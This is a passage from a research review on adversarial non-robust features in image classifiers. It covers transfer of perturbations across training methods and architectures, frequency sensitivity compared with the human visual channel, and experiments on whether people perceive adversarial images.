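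The linear classifier must then predict "cat" from whatever the frozen network kept. If the network kept only the truck, the classifier will fail, even if the discarded pattern is an excellent sign of cats. The test therefore measures whether a method preserves a faint signal as well as whether the signal is informative. Robust features don't have this handicap, because Li and colleagues set no limit on the changes that put them into a picture, whereas they limited the changes for non-robust features to an L2 norm of 0.5.

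The information a training method preserves depends on its task. *A simple, efficient and scalable contrastive masked autoencoder for learning visual representations* (Mishra, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) describes masked-image modelling as concentrating on coarse structure, while predicting noise encourages a network to reconstruct fine detail. A masked-image model might therefore ignore a faint, fine-grained pattern. But diffusion models, which learn to predict noise, still scored only 0.141 on Tiny-ImageNet. Perhaps the noise that diffusion training adds obscures a perturbation this small.

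The features were also of some use to at least one self-supervised method, contrastive learning, where their relative usefulness on CIFAR-10 was 0.433. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, contrastive learning reached 78.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so 0.433 corresponds to roughly 34%, more than three times the rate for guessing. Some of that accuracy could come from robust features. The pictures' visible content was chosen at random, as in the random-target dataset, where Goh found that robust features alone could give 23.5%.

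### Features from self-supervised networks

In an appendix, Li and colleagues made the test fairer by also extracting non-robust features from self-supervised networks and giving them to a supervised one. For contrastive learning, they altered random noise until the network represented it much like a real photograph, then gave the altered noise that photograph's label. For the other two methods, they altered noise until the network's output helped to reconstruct the photograph. The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing gives 10%.

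| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method did best with features from its own kind of network, though for masked-image features the lead over contrastive learning was negligible. The first row is the most informative. Supervised training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, even a faint one, so a tendency to ignore faint signals can't explain why the supervised network reached only 18.7% on pictures where a contrastive learner reached 60.0%.

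However, noise is a poor substitute for photographs. In Kumano and colleagues' experiments, supervised networks learned nothing about CIFAR-10 from perturbed noise, even when the perturbations came from another supervised network. Li and colleagues also repeated their test starting from real photographs. Contrastive features then gave 41.8% accuracy in contrastive learning and 22.2% in supervised learning. This is the best evidence for their view, because neither a supervised source nor the use of noise images explains the gap.

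Networks trained without labels are vulnerable too, so labels may not be the cause. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked self-supervised networks without using labels or choosing a task. They used PGD to push a network's representation of a picture as far as possible from the original one. In their example, one perturbed picture misled both a classifier and a program for outlining objects, which each relied on the network's output. If non-robust features are shortcuts, self-supervised training evidently produces them too.

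### Do perturbations transfer between methods?

If non-robust features are specific to one training method, perturbations should transfer poorly to networks trained by another. Li and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where perturbations transferred well among three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3) but poorly between training methods, even between supervised and contrastive ResNets. They concluded that the training method affects transfer much more than architecture does.

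That conclusion relied on three convolutional networks, which all process pictures by sliding small filters over them. Transformers are built differently, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) shows that this can greatly affect how often an attack works. In its benchmark, a basic attack computed on four convolutional networks at once fooled those four at least 99% of the time, but fooled four transformer-based designs only 32% to 68% of the time, although all eight had standard training.

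The results also depend on how the attack is set up. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive objective together with the random image alterations and extra output layers used in contrastive training, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Without these, it fell to 59.8%. An attack that pushed the representation away from the original one reduced accuracy to 33.2%, and a direct attack on classification reduced it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between methods isn't absolute.

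Much of the recent evidence concerns CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a hen". *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) reported that CLIP resisted one-step attacks computed for other models.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (*One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, 2025) tested whether attacks transfer in the opposite direction, from CLIP to supervised ImageNet classifiers. They computed attacks on either CLIP or a supervised ResNet-50, with "hen" as the target class, and counted how often other classifiers classified the resulting images as "hen". Their default L∞ budget was 32/255, four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the results for ViTs, a common type of transformer.

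| Attack | From ResNet-50, all targets | From CLIP, all targets | From ResNet-50, ViTs | From CLIP, ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6% | 9.4% | 24.5% | 23.5% |
| FFT | 65.3% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 23.6% |
| CGNC | 66.9% | 28.2% | 27.5% | 60.7% |

Overall, the attacks transferred much worse from CLIP. But this version of CLIP uses a ViT to process pictures, and against supervised ViTs its perturbations did about as well as those from the ResNet-50, or much better. Some of the apparent gap between training methods is therefore due to architecture. Architecture can't explain all of it, since CLIP's perturbations did worse against Swin, another transformer. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in training data. CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned web pictures, while the ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet, like the classifiers under attack.

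Xu and colleagues then designed an attack to transfer better. Using only CLIP, they computed a single perturbation for every picture, and randomly rotated, shifted and partly covered the pictures in the process. This perturbation made the supervised classifiers label pictures as "hen" 69.7% of the time on average, so CLIP and supervised classifiers must share some sensitivities. It is less clear whether they share *non-robust features*, because a perturbation of 32/255 is largely visible and may contain something that looks a little like a hen.

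Two studies of programs that detect AI-generated pictures found that attacks transferred between models, at least in some directions. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), perturbations of 8/255 computed through an imitation of CLIP's features made a ResNet-18 accept 45 of 117 generated pictures as real, but none of 122 attempts to make it reject a real picture succeeded. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports that attacks between detectors based on CLIP and on Swin succeeded about 56% of the time. Detectors based on DINOv2, a self-supervised network, largely resisted attacks from the other two, but attacks computed on DINOv2 succeeded against the CLIP and Swin detectors 28% to 31% of the time. Telling real pictures from generated ones may depend on different patterns from telling cats from dogs.

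CLIP can also respond to a perturbation without mistaking the picture for another class. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) attacked four supervised classifiers and gave the perturbed pictures to CLIP. The perturbations shifted CLIP's representations in a fairly consistent direction, which the researchers detected by comparing the pictures with captions such as "An image with noise". So CLIP represents these perturbations at least partly as damage to the picture. However, the attacks had no target class, and CLIP could detect the noise while also responding to patterns associated with the wrong class.

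The strongest counter-evidence comes from attacks on self-supervised networks. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate perturbations that disrupt the representations of two transformers, DINO and MAE. Both had learned without labels, DINO by matching different views of a picture and MAE by filling in hidden parts of one. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. They fooled two convolutional networks, a supervised ResNet-50 (81.7% of the time) and VGG-16 (96.8%). Perturbations made with MAE alone still fooled the ResNet-50 78.1% of the time.

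These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that perturbations barely transfer between methods, but they don't directly contradict the claim about features. The attack counts as a success whenever the supervised network gives any wrong answer, so it may work by destroying the signs of a dog that both networks use, without adding anything that either associates with cats. A targeted attack, which succeeds only if the network gives a chosen wrong answer, would better test whether the methods share non-robust features.

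Poor transfer between training methods is also weak evidence for method-specific shortcuts unless the same attack does transfer between models trained by the same method, a comparison that Li and colleagues made for supervised networks. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with blank white pictures and changed random pixel values, keeping each change that made a model's representation more like that of a chosen class. After fewer than 1% of the values had changed, CLIP ranked the intended class first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases, and the self-supervised DINOv3 did so in 85.8%. The pictures transferred only weakly between CLIP and DINOv3. But Gupta and colleagues describe them as specific to the model they were made for, so the difference in training method may not be why they transferred poorly.

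The evidence suggests that training methods share some weaknesses, and that the amount of transfer between methods depends heavily on the attack, the architecture and the training data. Li and colleagues are probably right that many non-robust features are much more useful to the method that produced them than to other methods. This evidence does not settle whether agreement among methods is a good test of whether a feature is real.

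### Usefulness in medical images

Useful non-robust features also occur outside photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton and colleagues found them in five medical datasets, including ultrasound and retinal scans, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by between 2 and 12 percentage points. On the retinal scans, for example, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.6%.

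As with the tissue samples, the advantage reversed once blur, noise or similar changes degraded the pictures. On the degraded retinal scans, the standard classifier scored 27.7% and the robust one 60.9%. The robust classifier did better on four of the five datasets. The exception was chest X-rays, where even a network trained only on non-robust features still did well on degraded pictures. Evidently, a classifier that is sensitive to an attacker's perturbation isn't always sensitive to blur or noise.

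These experiments extend the original finding to new kinds of pictures, but not to new training methods. Mouton and colleagues used supervised learning and the same convolutional design throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether the patterns would be useful to a self-supervised network.

### When non-robust features mislead

A useful feature only has to match the label on average, so it can point to the wrong class in some photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, without perturbing them. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained under an L2 budget of 1:

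| | Robust classifier right | Robust classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Standard classifier wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

They call the 2,140 pictures that only the robust classifier got right "jammed", because they believe non-robust features caused the standard one's errors. Across 17 robust classifiers of several designs, jammed pictures made up 3% to 5% of the total. Overall, the standard ResNet-50 still classified 2,862 more pictures correctly than the robust classifier, a lead of 5.7 percentage points.

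To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues filtered out fine detail. The standard classifier then got 31.8% of the jammed pictures right, but its accuracy on pictures both classifiers had got right fell from 100% to 85.1%. With a stronger filter, it still got only 23.7% of the pictures it alone had got right before filtering. Fine detail apparently helps the standard classifier with some pictures and misleads it on others.

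Some of the recovery would happen anyway, because Zhang and colleagues selected pictures that the standard classifier got wrong. Accuracy on them started at zero and could only rise. If many of these were borderline cases, almost any change would tip some of them back to the right answer. Cropping 2% from the edges, for example, moved 738 pictures out of the jammed set and 873 new ones into it. Two standard networks with different starting weights would disagree about some pictures, and repeating the tests on those pictures would show how much of the recovery is specific to non-robust features.

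The misleading fine detail doesn't seem to work on its own. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail of a jammed picture into another picture, the standard classifier gave the jammed picture's wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. Splitting a jammed picture into coarse and fine parts and recombining them preserved the wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so the splitting doesn't explain the low rate. They infer that fine detail misleads a classifier only in combination with the particular shapes around it. Xu and colleagues' universal perturbation doesn't depend on particular shapes, but unlike the detail in an ordinary photograph, it was optimised to work on any picture.

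Which photographs are jammed also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two jammed sets by dividing the number of photographs in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.40 to 0.47 when they changed only the robust classifier's budget, but typically below 0.15 between architectures. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.02, so some photographs do mislead several architectures. Most of the errors are not shared between architectures, however, even though all these networks learned from the same labelled pictures.

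## What the patterns consist of and why people miss them

The experiments so far show that networks can learn from perturbations, but not what a non-robust feature of a cat looks like. Mouton and colleagues say that people generally can't recognise such features, which look like noise on their own. They illustrate this with a CT slice of a right kidney and maps of the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. The robust classifier's map focuses on the relevant anatomy and stays stable when they perturb the slice, while the standard classifier's map looks almost like noise and changes a lot.

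But a map like this shows where a classifier is sensitive, not what it has learned to detect. The features could be statistical regularities that play no part in human vision. They could also be faint versions of familiar things, such as the texture of whiskers, that look like noise only because the map shows them out of context.

### Linear features on real photographs

The easiest features to inspect are linear ones, which are weighted sums of the pixel values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out how useful and how robust such a feature is. If $a$ is the list of weights and $x$ is an image minus the average image, the feature is

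$$f(x)=\frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|_\Sigma},\qquad \|a\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the images. The division gives the feature a variance of 1. Because the feature is linear, a perturbation $\delta$ changes its value by $f(\delta)$ whatever the image. The worst $\delta$ within an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ points straight along the weights, so the robust usefulness is

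$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness and the second is its fragility. If the weights have length 1, $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the photographs in that direction, so a feature is fragile if the photographs hardly vary along it. With a budget of 0.5, an attack reduces the usefulness of a feature with a standard deviation of 5 by 0.1, from 0.3 to 0.2. It reduces the usefulness of a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 by 1, from 0.02 to −0.98.

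Goh calculated how useful and how robust features were for distinguishing trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The features were the principal components of the photographs, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. Components made of fine detail were less useful and less robust than coarse ones. None was both useful and non-robust, so Goh had to construct features that were.

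One construction, the "ensemble", takes all the components below some level of robustness, flips the sign of any that point to the wrong class, and adds them up. Suppose there are 400 components like the weak one above. The label's influence on the sum grows 400-fold but the sum's standard deviation grows only 20-fold, so the usefulness rises from 0.02 to 0.4, while the fragility stays at 1. Goh considers the ensemble the closest match to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other construction, the "containment", is the mixture of a robust feature and meaningless noise that the fixed-target experiment rules out as an explanation. Goh says that finding a concise definition that separates the two types is still an open problem.

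If the non-robust features of real networks resemble ensembles, it isn't surprising that people can't see them, because each of the 400 parts means almost nothing by itself. But Goh's plot is weak evidence for that resemblance. An ensemble is also a single direction in the space of images, so whether useful, fragile directions seem to be missing depends on which directions the plot includes. A weighted sum of pixels is also far simpler than what a ResNet-50 computes.

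### Learning from fine detail

Goh distinguishes coarse from fine components by their spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, and a wave that goes from light to dark and back once across the picture has a frequency of one cycle per image. Low frequencies carry coarse shading, such as a dark animal against a light sofa, while high frequencies carry fine detail, such as individual hairs. A picture 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs a light pixel and a dark one.

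Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures with most of either the high or the low frequencies removed. Their standard classifier scored 76% on unfiltered pictures, and guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. When only the lowest frequencies remained, the pictures looked like globs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. When only high frequencies remained, accuracy was above 50%, although the detail was so faint that the researchers had to amplify it to show it in print.

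The filtered pictures provide more direct evidence than relabelling does that photographs contain useful patterns people barely see. No trained network determined what went into these pictures, so the second classifier can't have been copying a first one. The patterns do become visible when amplified, though, and some may be ordinary features such as fur or the edge of an ear.

The frequencies that carry useful information vary between datasets. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found this information spread across low and high frequencies in CIFAR-10, but mostly at low frequencies in the house numbers of SVHN. Classifiers don't necessarily use the coarse, low-frequency information in an image. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell to 18.6% on images severely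 filtered to leave only the lowest frequencies. A classifier trained with a penalty that made it rely on low frequencies scored 78.3% on the same images.

Yin and colleagues found non-robust features at lower frequencies as well as high ones. PGD perturbations of a standard classifier spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so they have a larger share of fine detail than photographs, which are mostly coarse, but they also contain plenty of coarse change. When Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, the standard classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They argue that this is why defences that remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, don't stop an attacker, who can find errors at lower frequencies.

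### Faint parts of recognisable things

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise. For example, a network might identify a dog by the texture of its nose. An attacker can change that texture without changing the dog's visible shape, and the change looks meaningless because the rest of the nose isn't there. Springer and colleagues call such features "entangled" with robust ones. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to accidents of the dataset unrelated to noses or ears.

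To find out, they trained networks on pictures in which only non-robust features were useful and tested them on pictures in which only robust features were. The training pictures came from random-target and fixed-target datasets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, whose "robustifying" procedure they used to make the test pictures.

If the two kinds of feature were independent, the test pictures would contain none of the useful features from training. A network trained on random-target pictures would score at chance, and one trained on fixed-target pictures would score below chance. The table shows the actual accuracies. The last four columns are for test pictures made with robust classifiers trained under increasing L2 budgets.

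| Dataset and training pictures | Ordinary test | ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random-target | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed-target | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random-target | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed-target | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The random-target scores on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence for entanglement, since Goh got 23.5% from leaked robust features alone. The fixed-target scores are some evidence for it, even though they are only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, because leaked or visible robust features should have pushed them below 10%.

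ImageNet-9 looks more convincing, with fixed-target scores around twice the 11% chance level that Springer and colleagues give. But it has the same nine classes as Restricted ImageNet, so 11% is too low a baseline if the test pictures included a similar excess of dogs. They may have, since an adversarially trained network scored 44.1% on ImageNet-9 pictures that carried only a standard classifier's features, while the equivalent score on CIFAR-10 was 9.9%.

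The robustified pictures could also contain non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on such pictures learned new non-robust features from them, so the faint patterns in the test may come partly from the classifier that made the pictures. Springer and colleagues conclude only that at least some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, which seems about right.

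Their transfer results fit this idea. A standard classifier scored 58.3% on CIFAR-10 pictures that carried another standard classifier's features, but 79.9% when the features came from a very slightly robust one (ε = 1/16). Similarly, targeted attacks computed on a standard ResNet-50 mostly failed against other architectures, while those computed on the slightly robust version did much better. A little adversarial training apparently removes patterns peculiar to one network and leaves those that other networks have learned too.

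Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, claimed that people can recognise non-robust features directly. They measured how much added noise each unit in a late layer of a network could tolerate before the prediction suffered. They called the tolerant units robust and the others non-robust, then generated pictures that strongly activated each group. For attacked images, the pictures from the non-robust units resembled the wrong class the network had chosen. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the non-robust units alone gave that wrong answer 93% to 98% of the time.

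These pictures are weaker evidence than they seem. Kim and colleagues selected the units separately for each image, using its correct label. On CIFAR-10, the units they called robust were 99.9% accurate by themselves, while the full network was only 79.7% accurate, so the selection must have revealed information about the correct label. Units left over from such a selection would tend to favour a wrong class anyway. The method for generating the pictures also penalises high frequencies, which makes recognisable results more likely. The main experiments used adversarially trained networks, which should have fewer non-robust features.

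### The narrow band people use

Some perturbations are probably too weak to notice, but people also rely on a narrower range of frequencies than networks do. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* by masking pictures with noise. They converted ImageNet photographs to grey, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added random noise confined to one octave (a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image). Fourteen people and 76 networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as "cat", "boat" and "chair".

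For each of seven octaves, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. If weak noise is enough, the viewer must depend on that octave, whereas it doesn't need an octave where even strong noise does no harm. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results and took its width at half height as the width of the viewer's "channel".

The human channel was 1.0 octave wide and varied very little between people. Earlier experiments had found a similarly narrow channel for letters and simple stripes. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to nearly 6. Noise well above or below the human band therefore reduces a network's accuracy while people still recognise the cat. A perturbation spread over all frequencies has much of its strength at frequencies people don't rely on for recognition, though behavioural experiments suggest that perturbations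 can still influence people slightly.

Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, note that an ideal observer would use every available frequency, so the channel is a property of people rather than of photographs. They looked for the channel's origin by scanning the brains of ten people with functional MRI, which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants viewed the same kinds of noisy pictures, and noise alone, while watching for colour changes in a dot at the centre of the screen. The researchers followed the signal from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the ventral temporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects.

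The paper reports two bandwidths. The first is the range of noise frequencies that activated a brain area when no picture was present. It widened from about 2 octaves in V1 to about 5 in the ventral temporal cortex. The second is the range of noise frequencies that disrupted a program that used brain activity to identify the picture a person was seeing. It stayed at about 2 octaves across these areas, close to the 1.5 octaves the paper gives for human behaviour and about half the width it gives for typical networks. The noise power needed to halve the program's accuracy rose eightfold from V1 to the ventral temporal cortex.

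Later areas of the brain still respond to noise at frequencies outside the narrow band, but that response doesn't disturb their representation of the object. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that V1 sets the width of the channel and later areas progressively reduce the effect of noise. The study used only ten photographs, and the participants weren't trying to recognise them. It also used random noise, which standard classifiers withstand far better than an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

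### Pushing networks towards the human band

In Subramanian and colleagues' 2023 data, among networks of the same design with increasing amounts of adversarial training, the more robust ones had wider channels. The widest of all 76 channels belonged to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. These results count against the researchers' suggestion that narrowing the broad channel, which they linked to vulnerability, should make networks robust.

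Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the idea directly. They started with networks trained both to classify pictures and to match activity recorded from human visual areas. This "neural guidance" makes networks more robust, especially when the activity comes from later areas. To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, they measured how the strength of successful perturbations was distributed across frequencies. Networks with a larger share between 28 and 56 cycles per image, which they treated as the human band, were more robust. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean exactly the same ordering.

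To test whether this strong correlation was causal, the researchers trained other networks to favour the human band without using any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they kept the human band intact and scrambled the phase of all other frequencies. Phase determines where the stripes of each wave fall, so scrambling it destroys shapes while preserving the amount of coarse and fine variation. The networks came to rely more on the human band but became less robust, and the stronger version of the training reduced robustness more. Preserving the human band in some pictures and the very lowest frequencies in others also left networks less robust than ordinary training did.

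Training networks only to favour low frequencies made them slightly more robust at best. The brain-guided networks gained more robustness with a much smaller shift towards low frequencies. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. Training a network to favour a frequency band does not determine which patterns it learns within that band.

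Their experiment doesn't fully settle whether a narrow channel would help. The networks relied more on the human band, but at least half of their training pictures were unaltered, so they may still have used a broad range of frequencies. The researchers also acknowledge that the brain's frequency preferences may depend on its built-in structure, which training pictures can't reproduce. Still, if frequency were the main difference between human and network vision, moving networks towards the human band should have helped at least a little. The narrow band helps explain why people overlook some perturbations, but not why networks are so easily fooled.

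### No list in words

Nobody can yet list a standard network's non-robust features for "cat" the way one might list ears, whiskers and a tail. If the features are ensembles like Goh's, there may be no short list, because hundreds of faint correlations wouldn't have separate names. If they are entangled with familiar things, some could be quite ordinary, such as the texture of a nose. But Springer and colleagues used noses and whiskers as illustrations, and their experiment didn't identify any particular pattern.

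The most promising tool for studying these patterns is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders find features in vision models that people can interpret and test by experiment. Researchers would have to find features that help identify cats in ordinary photographs and that a tiny perturbation can reverse, then work out what those features depict.

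Recent work on attacks has made only partial progress. In a preliminary study, Stevinson and colleagues applied ready-made autoencoders to CLIP, with 49,152 dictionary features for each layer's 768 dimensions, and compared 10,000 photographs with successfully attacked versions. When they replaced the activations in an early or middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, CLIP still got 98% to 99% of the attacked pictures wrong, so the dictionary preserves most of what makes the attack work. But the analysis covers how many features are active, how strongly, and how much the sets overlap. It doesn't identify what any of the features represents.

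*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) singles out particular features in models that describe pictures in words. It scores every dictionary feature on clean and attacked pictures, ranks the features by how closely they are associated with attacks, and uses the top ones to detect attacks. This works whether or not anyone knows what activates those features, and a feature that mostly signals an attack doesn't necessarily help the model recognise cats.

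## Whether people respond to the perturbations

Adversarial perturbations are often described as changes people can't see. This could mean that people can't tell a picture has changed, that they can't name the target class, or that the change has no effect on their choices. Any of these can be true without the others. If a picture of a dog is perturbed so that a classifier labels it a cat, someone may notice faint speckles and dismiss them as noise, or may notice nothing and still be slightly more likely to pick that picture when asked which of two looks more like a cat.

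Some perturbations are too small to test on people. In the best-known example, a network labels a panda "gibbon" after each pixel value changes by less than 1/255 of its range. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store so small a change. People's failure to see a gibbon in the saved picture is therefore not evidence about human vision.

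### Noticing that a picture has changed

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people online. Each person looked at 50 pictures of birds, 224 pixels wide, and judged whether each was perturbed. The pictures came from ten photographs, each shown in its original form and in four versions attacked with L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

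People did poorly at the two smaller budgets, and at 1/255 they almost always missed the change. At 4/255 they noticed it more than half the time, and at 8/255 more than 80% of the time. The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a perturbation that researchers often call imperceptible can be fairly easy to spot on a larger photograph.

Four out of five pictures in the survey were perturbed, so a habit of answering "perturbed" would have produced a high score at 8/255. Participants probably had no such habit, because they rarely reported noticing the smallest perturbations. A more serious limitation is that participants saw examples beforehand, were asked to look for more, and saw each photograph in several versions. Someone who sees a single picture without warning would presumably notice less.

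Researchers often infer that a perturbation is invisible without testing whether people can see it. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats perturbations of 2/255 as imperceptible because they pass thresholds on two measures of image quality. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which must exceed 40 decibels. Changing every pixel value by 2 steps on the 0–255 scale gives 42.1 decibels, so any perturbation within that budget passes this threshold, whatever its pattern. The paper also assumes that the perturbations hardly change brain activity. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study that found that the early visual cortex responds differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise, although such a difference needn't affect anyone's choices.

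*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a pilot experiment in which its perturbations were below the threshold at which people could detect noise. This kind of test can show whether people notice a change, but not whether the change influences them.

### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers and asked them to guess its answers. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling images", patterns of lines, blobs or coloured static that a network confidently labels as objects. For example, a network might label red cross-hatched lines "baseball".

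In the table, "people above chance" is Zhou and Firestone's own measure, the share of participants who matched the network more often than they would by guessing. "Average agreement" is the share of pictures on which a typical participant matched the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated most of these averages from the original data.

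| What people saw | What they chose from | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, asked "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
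| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

For the two experiments with 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone scored agreement as the percentage of participants who matched the network on at least 2 of the 48 pictures, plus half the percentage who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people choosing labels at random would score about 45%. None of the 335 participants in these experiments matched the network on half the pictures. People did better than chance, as Zhou and Firestone claimed, but they still disagreed with the network about most of the pictures.

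Agreement also varied greatly from picture to picture. One fooling image labelled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence. Others share a colour or a shape with the object the network named. On 21 of the 48 pictures, people did no better than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from such loose resemblances. They showed people ten of the fooling images with four possible labels for each. When the three alternatives were random, 100 people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For another 100 people, the researchers picked alternatives that suited the image about as well as the network's label. For a glowing orange curve that the network had called a volcano, these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, although the network had been more than 99% confident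 when choosing among all 1,000 labels.

Some of this drop occurred because the researchers chose alternatives that people would find plausible. The drop suggests that rough resemblance explains most of the earlier agreement, but not that people saw nothing in the pictures. Changing the pictures gives stronger evidence. For the same ten classes, agreement was well above chance for the fooling images that an earlier group had found most typical and below chance for those it had found least typical, although the network was equally confident about both. Dujmović and colleagues then made new static-like images with a gradient attack and asked people which of three best matched a class. People chose at chance level overall and did not do reliably better on any individual picture.

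None of these pictures resembles the perturbed dog. The fooling images don't start from a photograph. The altered digits have up to 14% of their pixels changed, often in important places. The altered photographs have a visible patch in one corner, which sometimes looks like a miniature of the target class, and the 3D objects have visible markings. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see the gibbon in a faintly perturbed panda, even with only two labels to choose from.

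They suggested that the reason might be the eye's limited resolution and sensitivity to contrast, rather than the way people classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues disagree. They point out that the same algorithm produces some images people can decipher and others they can't, and that some attacks visibly change an object's colour or pose. These objections are about visible changes, so eyesight could still explain why people miss perturbations that change each pixel value by only a few steps.

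Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier can't express this distinction because it has to pick one of its labels, and the participants in these experiments couldn't express it either. Similarly, someone asked which of two pictures of a vase looks more like a cat can choose one without seeing a cat in it.

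### Choosing after a brief glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations of photographs affect people's choices. They showed 38 people each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns. The participants then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. With so little time, people make mistakes even on ordinary photographs, so a small influence on their choices could be detectable.

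The researchers computed the perturbations on ten networks at once. They gave some of the networks an extra layer that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The budget of 32/255 was large enough for people to notice the perturbations on the screen. Without a time limit, people generally still gave these pictures their original label.

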